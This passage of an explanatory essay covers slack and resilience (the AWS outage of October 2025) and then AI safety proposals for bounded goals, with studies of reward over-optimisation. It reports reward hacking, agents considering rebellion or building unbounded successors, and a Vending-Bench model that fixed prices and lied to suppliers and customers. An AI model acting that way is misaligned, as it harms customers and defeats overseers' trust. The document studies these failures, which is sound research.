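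Netflix reported one fairly good test of its practice with Chaos Monkey. In September 2014, AWS had to restart many of its machines to fix a security flaw. The restarts affected 218 of the more than 2,700 servers that ran Netflix's main database, and 22 of them failed to restart. Netflix's software replaced those automatically, and customers noticed no interruption. Netflix credited its practice with Chaos Monkey, but it also had spare copies of its data, and there was no similar service without that practice to compare it with.

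Fault injection also has limits. Switching off one server at a time will not reveal a failure that starts only when thousands of machines restart together, and a test large enough to find it might cause the outage that engineers want to prevent. Huang and colleagues therefore reproduced metastable failures in small test applications, where they could vary the size and length of the shock. They found that vulnerability is a matter of degree, so a service that survives a short fault may fail after a slightly longer one.

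### The AWS outage of October 2025

A large AWS outage in 2025 involved several of these mechanisms. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the software that automatically updates the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs look up these addresses in DNS, the internet's directory. One component of the software writes plans for updating the directory, and three independent copies of another component carry them out, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

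Late on 19 October one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was new enough before it started, but by the time it updated the main entry for the Northern Virginia region, another copy had installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster copy then deleted the old plan as part of its routine clean-up, which left the entry empty. Programs could no longer find the database, and the automation could not repair the entry. The extra copies protected the system against the loss of any one of them, but they also allowed two of them to interfere with each other.

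Engineers restored the directory by 2:25 the next morning, after about two and a half hours, but the outage lasted another twelve hours. AWS rents out virtual servers that run on a huge number of physical machines, and a management system has to renew a lease with each one every few minutes. Many leases had expired during the fault. When the database returned, the management system tried to renew them all, but this took so long that leases timed out before it had finished, adding more renewals to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Servers already running stayed healthy, but customers could not start new ones.

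Engineers had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other fixes, they limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. The machines had renewed all the leases by 5:28. A backlog of network settings then delayed new servers, and an automatic safety check wrongly classified some healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 to restore capacity.

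AWS afterwards promised to limit how much capacity the safety check can remove at once, to slow incoming work when queues grow and to test the recovery of the lease system regularly. None of these changes requires many more servers. The company had tested the system at large scale, but judging by these remedies, the tests had not covered recovery from many leases expiring at once. Like the foresters in Carlson and Doyle's model, its engineers had protected the service well against the failures they expected but left it vulnerable to one they did not.

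### Who pays for slack

InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) reports that the DynamoDB outage revived a debate about whether customers should pay to run their services in several regions. Customers who already kept copies of their DynamoDB data elsewhere could still reach those copies. Suppose a second region costs a company $200,000 a year and a 15-hour outage happens every three years, an average of five hours a year. The second region would be worth the cost for a payments firm that loses $100,000 an hour, because it would save an average of $500,000 a year, but not for a shop that loses $20,000 an hour and would save only $100,000.

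Slack is generally worth its cost if the yearly chance of a shock exceeds the yearly cost of the slack divided by the loss it would prevent. Managers rarely know that chance, but sometimes a rough guess is enough. The carmaker's stock of chips is worth holding if the yearly chance of a halt exceeds just 1.5%. Its stock of batteries is worth holding only if that chance exceeds 30%, so the decision depends on an estimate that may be badly wrong. When slack is cheap compared with the loss, the resilience school and the decision analysts will usually give the same advice.

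Even if they agree, they may not get the slack, because whoever pays for it often receives only part of the benefit. Suppose each car the factory fails to build also costs dealers, suppliers and buyers $5,000, and a four-month halt comes once in a century. The stock of chips then prevents an average loss of $4 million a year, more than the $3 million it costs. But the carmaker receives only $2 million of that saving, so it is better off without the stock.

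Capital rules make every bank hold a buffer against losses, and borrowers pay for part of it through slightly higher interest rates. When a buffer is too small, the cost can fall on others. After guaranteeing all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, the American deposit insurer recovered the cost through a special charge on other banks, mainly large ones. Cloud providers usually compensate customers for an outage with a credit towards their bill, which may be worth far less than the business the customers lost.

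A government can also keep reserves itself, as the United States does with its national stockpile of medical supplies. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the country distributed about 85 million high-grade masks from it. Officials then gave priority to other supplies and did not fully replace the masks, and hospitals ran short in 2020.

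## Arguments for giving AI systems bounded goals

Developers often train an AI system by giving it a score to raise, such as the time users spend watching videos. The score is a proxy objective, a measurable substitute for what the developers want, and it can rise without giving them more of what they want. A fishery agency that maximises tonnes landed also has a proxy objective, but it works slowly, and people can object along the way. Some AI researchers fear that a very capable system would keep raising its proxy while other things that matter decline, a failure called runaway optimisation. They propose limiting how much of a quantity the system seeks, or how hard it searches for ways to get it.

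### Why an incomplete objective does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that optimising an incomplete objective eventually does harm under certain conditions. In their model, a person relies on a robot to change the world. The person cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective covers only some of them. The theorem assumes that:

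- the person always prefers more of each attribute, other things being equal
- the attributes compete for limited resources
- the robot's objective rises with every attribute it includes and ignores at least one other
- the robot eventually pushes its objective as high as the resources allow
- any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad for the person
- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious harm.

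The proof starts from the state that scores highest on the robot's objective among all the states the person would accept. From there, the robot can still raise the score by taking a little from an omitted attribute to increase an included one. The highest-scoring state overall must therefore be one the person would not accept.

A valley with 100 units of water a year illustrates the result. An AI system sends x units to crops and leaves y in the river. Residents value both, with diminishing returns, so their utility is ln x + ln y. The system's objective is x alone.

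| Water for crops (the proxy) | Water left in the river | Residents' utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Residents benefit until crops receive half the water, so the objective would look sound at first. Further increases harm them, and the last 1% improvement in the proxy does more harm than all the earlier steps combined.

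The system would do no harm if residents regarded river water and crop water as interchangeable, with utility x + y. If a law instead kept at least 40 units in the river, the system would stop at 60 for crops, and utility would be 7.78, higher than at the start. A safe operating space therefore prevents harm here even with a bad objective, provided it protects the attribute the objective omits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective because the others are harder to measure. Total utility rises at first, then falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the objective includes.

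### How accurate a proxy has to be

The theorem covers only objectives that leave an attribute out completely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that a simplified objective might instead give some weight to everything people value. The paper examines how close such an objective must be to human values to rule out disaster.

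Cross and colleagues give an example in which an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one train turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, because the trains then crash. If training gives the system the right value for three of the four outcomes but a value of 1 for the crash, the system will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrong value will let some catastrophic objective through. They prove only that such an objective exists, and do not show how likely training is to produce it.

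Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information a designer would need to provide to make a fixed objective safe for a highly capable agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. The minimum number of bits is

D / p

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the required performance exceeds what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary goal. Suppose p is one in a million, outcomes have values between −1 and 1, and the designer requires an average of 0.5 where an arbitrary goal would give about 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions of terabytes for a coding agent, because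 they suppose that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes.

The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare. The theorem also assumes that an agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. A system may learn more from real training data than either version allows.

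Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Under a mild condition, very little information about what people want is enough to construct an objective that improves on the starting point, provided the agent optimises it only weakly. This supports mild optimisation, which is any method that makes an agent look for a good enough action instead of the highest-scoring one. Designers would still have to work out how weak the optimisation should be.

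### Satisficing

The simplest form of mild optimisation is satisficing, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a satisficer as an agent that takes the first action whose score exceeds a threshold. In the valley, a satisficer with a threshold of 60 units for crops might raise the supply gradually from 20 and stop at 60, leaving 40 in the river. But sending all 100 units to crops also passes the threshold, so the agent will drain the river if it considers that plan first.

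The threshold also has to be low enough for more than one option to meet it. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) uses the example of an animal that needs food every other day and looks for a feeding ground that provides it at least half the time. Suppose three grounds have food on 80%, 70% and 40% of days. The first two meet a threshold of 50%, but only the first meets a threshold of 75%, so a satisficer with the higher threshold behaves like a maximiser.

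*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that aims for an expected total within a range, such as 55 to 65 units. At each step, its algorithm shifts or narrows the range to fit what the next action can achieve. A satisficer is the special case in which the top of the range is the highest total possible. The upper limit rules out always sending 100 units to crops. However, the agent could still average 60 by sending 100 units in six years out of ten and none in the other four, so the designer must also limit variation if extremes do harm.

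### Quantilising

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the "quantilizer", a method that directly limits the probability of extreme actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades that careful human traders would make. It ranks the actions by the proxy and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions they might take.

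The safety guarantee follows in two lines. If the trusted distribution gives an action probability P(a), the quantiliser gives it at most P(a)/q. For any harm h(a) that is never negative,

expected harm ≤ Σ [P(a)/q] h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

With q = 0.1, a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution has at most a one-in-100,000 chance under the quantiliser. The designer only needs to know that disastrous actions are rare under the trusted distribution, not which actions they are.

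A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how much the result of quantilising depends on q. A system chooses between three possible answers to a question. The trusted distribution gives the first two answers a probability of 49% each and the third 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. The table shows the result of applying quantilising to these numbers.

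| Method | Chance of the worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted distribution | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 0.40 |

Both quantilisers do better than the trusted distribution, whereas the maximiser does much worse. The milder quantiliser does best because the proxy is right about the first two answers and wrong only about a rare one.

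The guarantee weakens when the agent acts repeatedly. A risk of one in 100,000 per choice becomes a total risk of about 1% over 1,000 independent choices. If a disaster requires ten particular steps and the agent quantilises each step separately with q = 0.1, the disaster can become ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Quantilising whole plans avoids this multiplication, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans.

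A quantiliser is also unlikely to find solutions that its trusted distribution almost never produces. If careful researchers would find a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would find it at most once in 100 million. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects both satisficers and quantilisers as inefficient safety measures because they restrict planning everywhere, including where strong optimisation would be harmless.

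### Homeostatic goals and concave utilities

A homeostatic goal is to keep a quantity near a target, so that too much counts as failure just as too little does. The usual reward is

R = −(x − t)²

where x is the quantity and t the target. A graph of this reward is an inverted U with its peak at t. Warm-blooded animals, Holling's counterexample to his own theory, regulate their temperature in a broadly similar way. Some AI safety researchers argue that many human needs have this shape, since people suffer from too much food or heat as well as too little.

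Suppose the valley's AI system has a target of 60 units of water for crops. Sending more would not raise its score, so 40 units can stay in the river even though the river is not part of its objective. Unlike a satisficer, the system has a reason to reject a plan that sends 100 units to crops, because that plan scores −1,600.

For several quantities, a designer can add the rewards, with weights w for their importance:

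R = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − tᵢ)²

This function is concave, meaning that its graph curves downwards. Because the penalty is the square of the shortage, the next unit of water is most valuable where the shortage is greatest. Suppose crops and households are each 10 units short of water, they have equal weight, and the system has 10 units to give. If it gives them all to crops, the reward is −100. If it gives 5 to each, the reward is −25 − 25 = −50, so it shares them. If the penalty were proportional to the shortage instead, both plans would score −10 and the system would have no reason to share.

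Some goals, such as wealth, have no natural upper target. Advocates of homeostatic goals would give these diminishing returns, for example by using the logarithm of wealth. In general, a concave utility u satisfies

u((a + b)/2) ≥ [u(a) + u(b)]/2

so, for two goods with the same utility function, equal amounts are at least as good as an unequal split of the same total.

Diminishing returns alone do not limit how far an agent pursues a goal. An agent whose only goal is to maximise ln x will still send every unit of water to crops, because ln x rises whenever x does. Diminishing returns restrain the agent only if it has another goal that requires the water or if getting more involves risk.

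Risk matters in a proposal by Thornley and MacAskill for dealing with AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe the idea and train language models to have the preference it requires, with results that vary between models. The recommended utility for resources worth x dollars is

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

With α = 0.01, the agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. Its utility cannot rise above zero, however rich it becomes. Offered a choice between a certain $500 and a rebellion that brings either unlimited wealth or nothing, it will rebel only if the chance of success exceeds 99.3%. An agent that maximises expected wealth might rebel at a far smaller chance of success, so people could not afford to pay it to cooperate. The cautious forester in the model by Newman and colleagues also has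 a concave utility.

### Penalties for straying from a trusted policy

Developers already use a form of mild optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to raise a score learned from people's judgements. They start with a trusted policy, usually the model before this training, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. A policy here is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The system maximises

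average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the trusted one and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)], is zero if the policies are identical and grows as they separate. The best policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

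In the example with three answers, average true quality is 0.82 with β = 0.1, 0.86 with β = 0.03, and 0.55 with β = 0.005. As with quantilising, moderate optimisation improves on the trusted policy, but strong optimisation makes the worst answer common.

The KL penalty can fail badly when the proxy makes rare, enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as true value plus error. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.) The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential, as with a power law. The paper proves that, for heavy-tailed rewards, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

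Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but occasionally produces an output with an enormous error. For example, it could raise the average reward by at least 10 by producing outputs with rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases, or above a million in 0.001% of cases. The table gives the KL divergence for two reward distributions, one in which the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ and one in which it is e^(−x).

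| Rewards above | Share of outputs | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | about 10 |

With the power law, the system can make the penalty negligible by choosing rarer and more extreme outputs. People gain almost nothing, because nearly all the outputs are the same as before and the rest score highly only through error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that true value may then be no higher than under the trusted policy. They call this failure to improve "catastrophic", but it is milder than the disasters that worry Marklund and colleagues.

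If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the penalty works, and loosening it can raise true value without limit. Independence is a demanding condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of true value but are large only for mediocre outputs, so selecting for a very high score selects mediocre outputs. Two open reward models they examined appeared light-tailed, but they doubt that the errors were independent.

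Satisficing has the same weakness. If an agent picks at random among outputs that score above a threshold, and the scoring errors are independent of true value and heavy-tailed enough, raising the threshold eventually brings average true value back to that of the trusted policy.

Capping the reward of each output removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues point out that capped rewards give a trading system no incentive to consider very large gains or losses, which matter a great deal in finance. If designers cap only the average reward, the system can still reach the cap through a few extremely high scores.

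A chi-squared penalty may work better than a KL penalty. The policy in the first row of the table raises the probability of an event from one in a billion to 1%, a ten-million-fold increase. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 could make the event at most ten times as likely. The policy's KL divergence is only 0.15, but its chi-squared penalty, which depends on the square of the new probability, divided by the old probability, would be about 100,000. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies this penalty to how often the system reaches each situation and takes each action there, and proves that true reward then improves under its definition of a proxy. Designers still need a trusted policy under which the proxy is informative.

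### Spending without limit on certainty

Critics argue that an agent with a bounded goal may still do unbounded things to be sure of achieving it. Suppose that the valley's system must supply 60 units of water to crops, and its gauges make it 99% certain that it has. One more gauge would raise that to 99.9%, and two more to 99.99%. If the reward is the probability of success, with no penalty for adding equipment, the agent will keep adding gauges, then guards and spare reservoirs.

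Charging the agent for resources gives it a reason to stop acquiring them. If success is worth $1,000 and each gauge costs $5, the first extra gauge adds $9 of expected value and the second adds only $0.90, so the agent buys one. Advocates of homeostatic goals add that an agent that spent too much on any single objective would do worse on the others. Both arguments depend on someone including the relevant costs.

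Risk aversion can make the problem worse when an agent faces possible losses. With α = 0.01, the agent that cooperates for $500 would also pay about $540 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of only $10. A designer who wants the agent to avoid gambles must also make sure that nobody can threaten it with large losses.

### Building an unbounded successor

Another objection is that an agent with bounded goals might build or modify another agent that lacks those bounds. If a designer penalises an agent for effort, the agent may find it easy to copy itself without the penalty and let the copy do the work. The copy would then pursue the original goal with no limit on its effort. A satisficer could likewise build a maximiser if that were the first plan it found that passed its threshold.

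One objection to bounded goals is that an agent might build a copy of itself that maximises one of its goals. Advocates of homeostatic goals reply that an agent with several goals would count any damage the copy did to the others and would design the copy to respect them. This reply covers only the goals the agent has been given. Quantilising offers a more general defence, because building a maximiser is one of the actions whose probability it limits. If that action has a probability of one in a million under the trusted distribution, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 takes it with a probability of at most one in 100,000. This guarantee does not protect against people who deliberately remove the limit.

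### Losing to maximisers in competition

Bounded agents may also lose to unbounded competitors. If a company with a bounded system grows by 5% a year and an equally large rival with a maximiser grows by 10%, the bounded company's share of their combined size falls from 50% to 28% after 20 years. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an agent's capabilities also limits the value it can produce, and they describe reducing risk without this loss as an important open problem.

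Advocates can reply that a maximiser may also harm its owner if its proxy is wrong, as in the example with three answers. But a company has less reason to limit how strongly its system optimises when most of the harm falls on others. Banks have the same incentive to hold too little capital, so regulators require all of them to hold buffers. A similar rule for AI systems would need a way to check how strongly a system optimises, which is harder to measure than a bank's capital.

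### Who chooses the targets

Someone has to choose the target for every homeostatic goal, and a bad choice can remove the benefit. If 100 units of water are available and the target for crops is 99, only one unit is left for the river. Targets that cannot all be met are especially dangerous. If the targets are 80 units for crops and 80 for households, the system will give each 50 and leave the river dry, because the water runs out before either target is met. With targets of 30 and 30, it would leave 40 units in the river.

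Advocates can answer that designing a maximiser involves similar choices, since someone must set the weights of its goals. Moderate errors in a target may also do little harm. In the valley, a target of 60 gives residents a utility of 7.78, close to the best possible 7.82, whereas maximising crops leaves the river dry.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function, so pure maximisation must eventually fail. If that is right, people may find it easier to agree on a range of acceptable river levels than to value every possible trade-off between the river and crops. But they would still have to decide what to do when two ranges conflict.

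People can also revise the objective as they learn. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the objective always includes the attributes people currently care most about. When the valley has 20 units for crops and 80 for the river, one more unit is worth four times as much for crops as for the river, so residents would first tell the system to increase the crops' share, then stop it when that share reaches 50. If the system also holds constant every attribute outside its current objective, repeated updates eventually reach the best possible state.

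This approach resembles adaptive management and shares some of its weaknesses. The robot must not waste resources, must change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and must not interfere with their ability to correct it. Without the first condition, it could do enormous harm for a tiny gain in its objective, and in the worst case the only safe response would be to switch it off at once.

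### Whether a maximiser would value balance by itself

Decision analysts would say that the valley's system fails because its objective omits the river. A system that maximised ln x + ln y would choose 50 units for each without any target, threshold or penalty. On this view, bounded goals only compensate for a flawed objective, and designers should improve the objective instead.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) proves a result that supports this reply. If the proxy is within ε of true value for every available policy, then the policy that maximises the proxy has a true value at most 2ε below that of the best policy. In the worst case, the proxy is ε too high for the chosen policy and ε too low for the best one. If the error never exceeds 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, people lose at most 0.1, however strongly the system optimises.

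The guarantee requires a small error for every policy, including untried ones. At the railway junction, the average error over the four outcomes is 0.25, but the error for the crash is 1, and the maximiser chooses the crash. A test of normal operations would find no error, because the trains never crash then. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* similarly notes that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for policies reached through optimisation.

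Designers can safely maximise a proxy if they can bound its error everywhere, but if they know only that a trusted distribution of actions rarely does harm, they have good reason to quantilise instead. If the hidden harm could fall on any actions, and designers want to keep the worst possible expected harm below 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, they must ensure that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution. The quantiliser is the policy with the highest proxy score that meets this constraint, so in this case optimising while accounting for what the designers don't know leads to mild optimisation.

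## Tests of runaway optimisation in AI systems

Advocates of bounded goals assume that AI systems will push a measured objective past the point where it serves people. Some researchers test this by training a model to raise an imperfect score and checking separately whether its answers improve. Others test whether a trained model shows restraint in a long task that calls for it. The training experiments have given fairly clear results, but the long tasks are harder to interpret because a model that accumulates one resource may be pursuing it or merely repeating itself.

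### Pushing a learned reward too hard

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model learns to give answers that score highly on a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this can go before it does harm. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers to serve as proxies.

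The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. True quality then followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For this method, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration.

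| Answers generated | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with 60,000, which is better evidence than fitting a curve after seeing all the results. For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(α − β ln d). Quality again rises and then falls, but returns to its starting level only at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

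Larger reward models and more training data improved true quality. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but true quality peaked at almost the same distance for both, so the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

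Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, a gain in true quality of

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If true quality and the error in measuring it have equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, and true quality never falls. It can fall only if the errors have heavier tails or are largest for the kinds of answer that optimisation favours.

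### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train on human preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits them.

To train a model on questions with no single right answer, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that another model checks the answers against. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters this way on medical and science questions. A weaker judge model supplied the reward, and a stronger judge graded the trained model on separate questions every 20 steps. In the medical test, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. In the science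 test, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. A constant bias in either judge could not explain why one score fell while the other rose.

Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving a random 30 to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no shortcut raised the reward every time. With about half the criteria left out, the largest model's average science score late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4%, and its medical score was 30.1% instead of 28.2%. Peak scores hardly changed, and quality still fell after the peak. Resilience researchers might see this as a benefit of variation, though a decision analyst could equally call the method a better way to optimise.

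*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the start, or fall and then recover. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test examples, while its answers grew by an average of 86 words and used more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test set, accuracy had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, when the KL divergence from the original model was still below 0.01. A small divergence therefore does not guarantee safety, as Kwa and colleagues had proved for heavy-tailed rewards.

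Partial credit in a reward can hide a decline in accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward held at 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that regular updates can make an incomplete objective safe depends on the system changing slowly enough for people to respond. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) shows that they may have little time. In its experiments, researchers repeatedly updated a reward model that predicted only an expert model's numerical scores. Each update corrected the reward model, but training over-optimised it again within 200 steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert model's written feedback was less prone to over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated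 retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

### Four balancing tasks

Most of those experiments trained a model to raise a score. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) instead tested whether already trained models would respect limits and balance goals over a long task. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, and ran each model ten times per task, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received a written report of the current state, replied with one or two whole numbers, and then received its rewards as text. The history of earlier steps remained in its input.

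| Task | What earned the best reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest potatoes that regrow | A large, lasting harvest without big swings | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| Keep one variable near a target | Staying within a band around the target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two variables near their targets | Staying within both bands | Both models sometimes drove one variable far above its target |
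| Divide up to 10 units a step between two goals | Balanced totals | Both models often gave everything to one goal |

The rewards had the shapes that advocates of bounded goals recommend. Tasks with targets used an inverted U with a flat top, so that small deviations from the target did not lower the reward, and the last task used diminishing returns.

In one potato run, GPT-4o mini let the crop reach its maximum of 20 and was still cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 at the end. The crop had been regrowing by about 40% a step, so the model could have harvested 5 every step indefinitely. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested more, which slowed the regrowth, but it never used up the crop.

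The most striking failures came in the task with two variables. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both close to their targets for 41 steps. It then kept adding to the second variable until that variable was more than 200 above its target of 100. The model should have added nothing and waited for the variable to drift down. In another run, the model raised its additions by five at a time, with a few interruptions, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99, and the second variable ended almost 11,000 above its target. In both runs, the model continued to regulate the first variable well.

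Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure in the task with diminishing returns began as a sensible correction. The second goal was ahead, so the model moved from an even split to 6 and 4, then 7 and 3, then 8 and 2. By step 7 the totals were 149 and 151. The model then kept shifting units to the first goal, rather than returning to an even split, until that goal received all ten. The final totals were 1,076 and 154. With logarithmic returns, another unit for the second goal would by then have added seven times as much as another unit for the first.

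Pihlakas and Kuriakose also added a sentence to the instructions saying that balance was beneficial. Both models did better but still sometimes failed. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini went from an even split to giving everything to the second goal in five steps, and stayed there. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post on the same research by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that models rarely recovered after such a flip, though some runs finished without failing.

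### How far the BioBlue results reach

Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the failures partly by hand and report no failure rates. They argue that averages would hide the pattern, because flips start at different steps and favour different goals. That is a good reason not to average the runs, but counting the failed runs would avoid the problem. The estimated failure rate would still be imprecise, since if five of ten runs failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The raw records are public, so other researchers could make the count.

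The February 2026 revision covers the same two models, so it cannot show whether 2026 models, which can handle much longer tasks, would fail in the same way.

The comparison with a runaway optimiser is also limited, because the reward fell in BioBlue's runaway cases, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiments the proxy score rises while quality falls. Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, notes that the rewards became negative and the model did not respond to them. The models were therefore increasing a quantity that earned them penalties, rather than over-optimising the score they received.

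### Shared fisheries and simulated businesses

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) presented GovSim, which tests restraint in groups. In its fishing scenario, five agents run by language models share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and can discuss the results, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. The group can take 50 tonnes a month, or 10 per agent, indefinitely. If each agent takes 12 tonnes a month, the lake is empty in the third month.

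Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in this and two similar scenarios. All but the most capable failed to sustain the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups did better when the agents could talk and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Many weaker models could not predict the long-term effects of their own catch. A collapse in GovSim can therefore come from poor prediction as easily as from a tendency to maximise.

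Better reasoning does not always lead to restraint, however. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a game in which each player could contribute to a common fund or keep the money. OpenAI's o1 models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, cooperated much less than some models without that training. Keeping the money maximises a player's own payoff, so this result looks more like optimisation than the collapses in GovSim do.

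Pihlakas and colleagues compare their findings with *Vending-Bench* (2025), a longer business simulation in which Backlund and Petersson had models manage a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance after it misread a delivery schedule. These failures had no clear connection with when the model's memory of the conversation filled up. Most look like confusion rather than the single-minded pursuit of profit.

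Andon Labs, the company behind *Vending-Bench*, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned more than any earlier model in a later version of the simulation. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and its methods included fixing prices with competitors and lying to suppliers and customers. Unlike the models in BioBlue, it pursued its stated objective competently, and the harm came from what the objective left out. A decision analyst would blame the instructions, though a business owner might well give such instructions without expecting anyone to take them literally.

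### Frontier models that pursue the score

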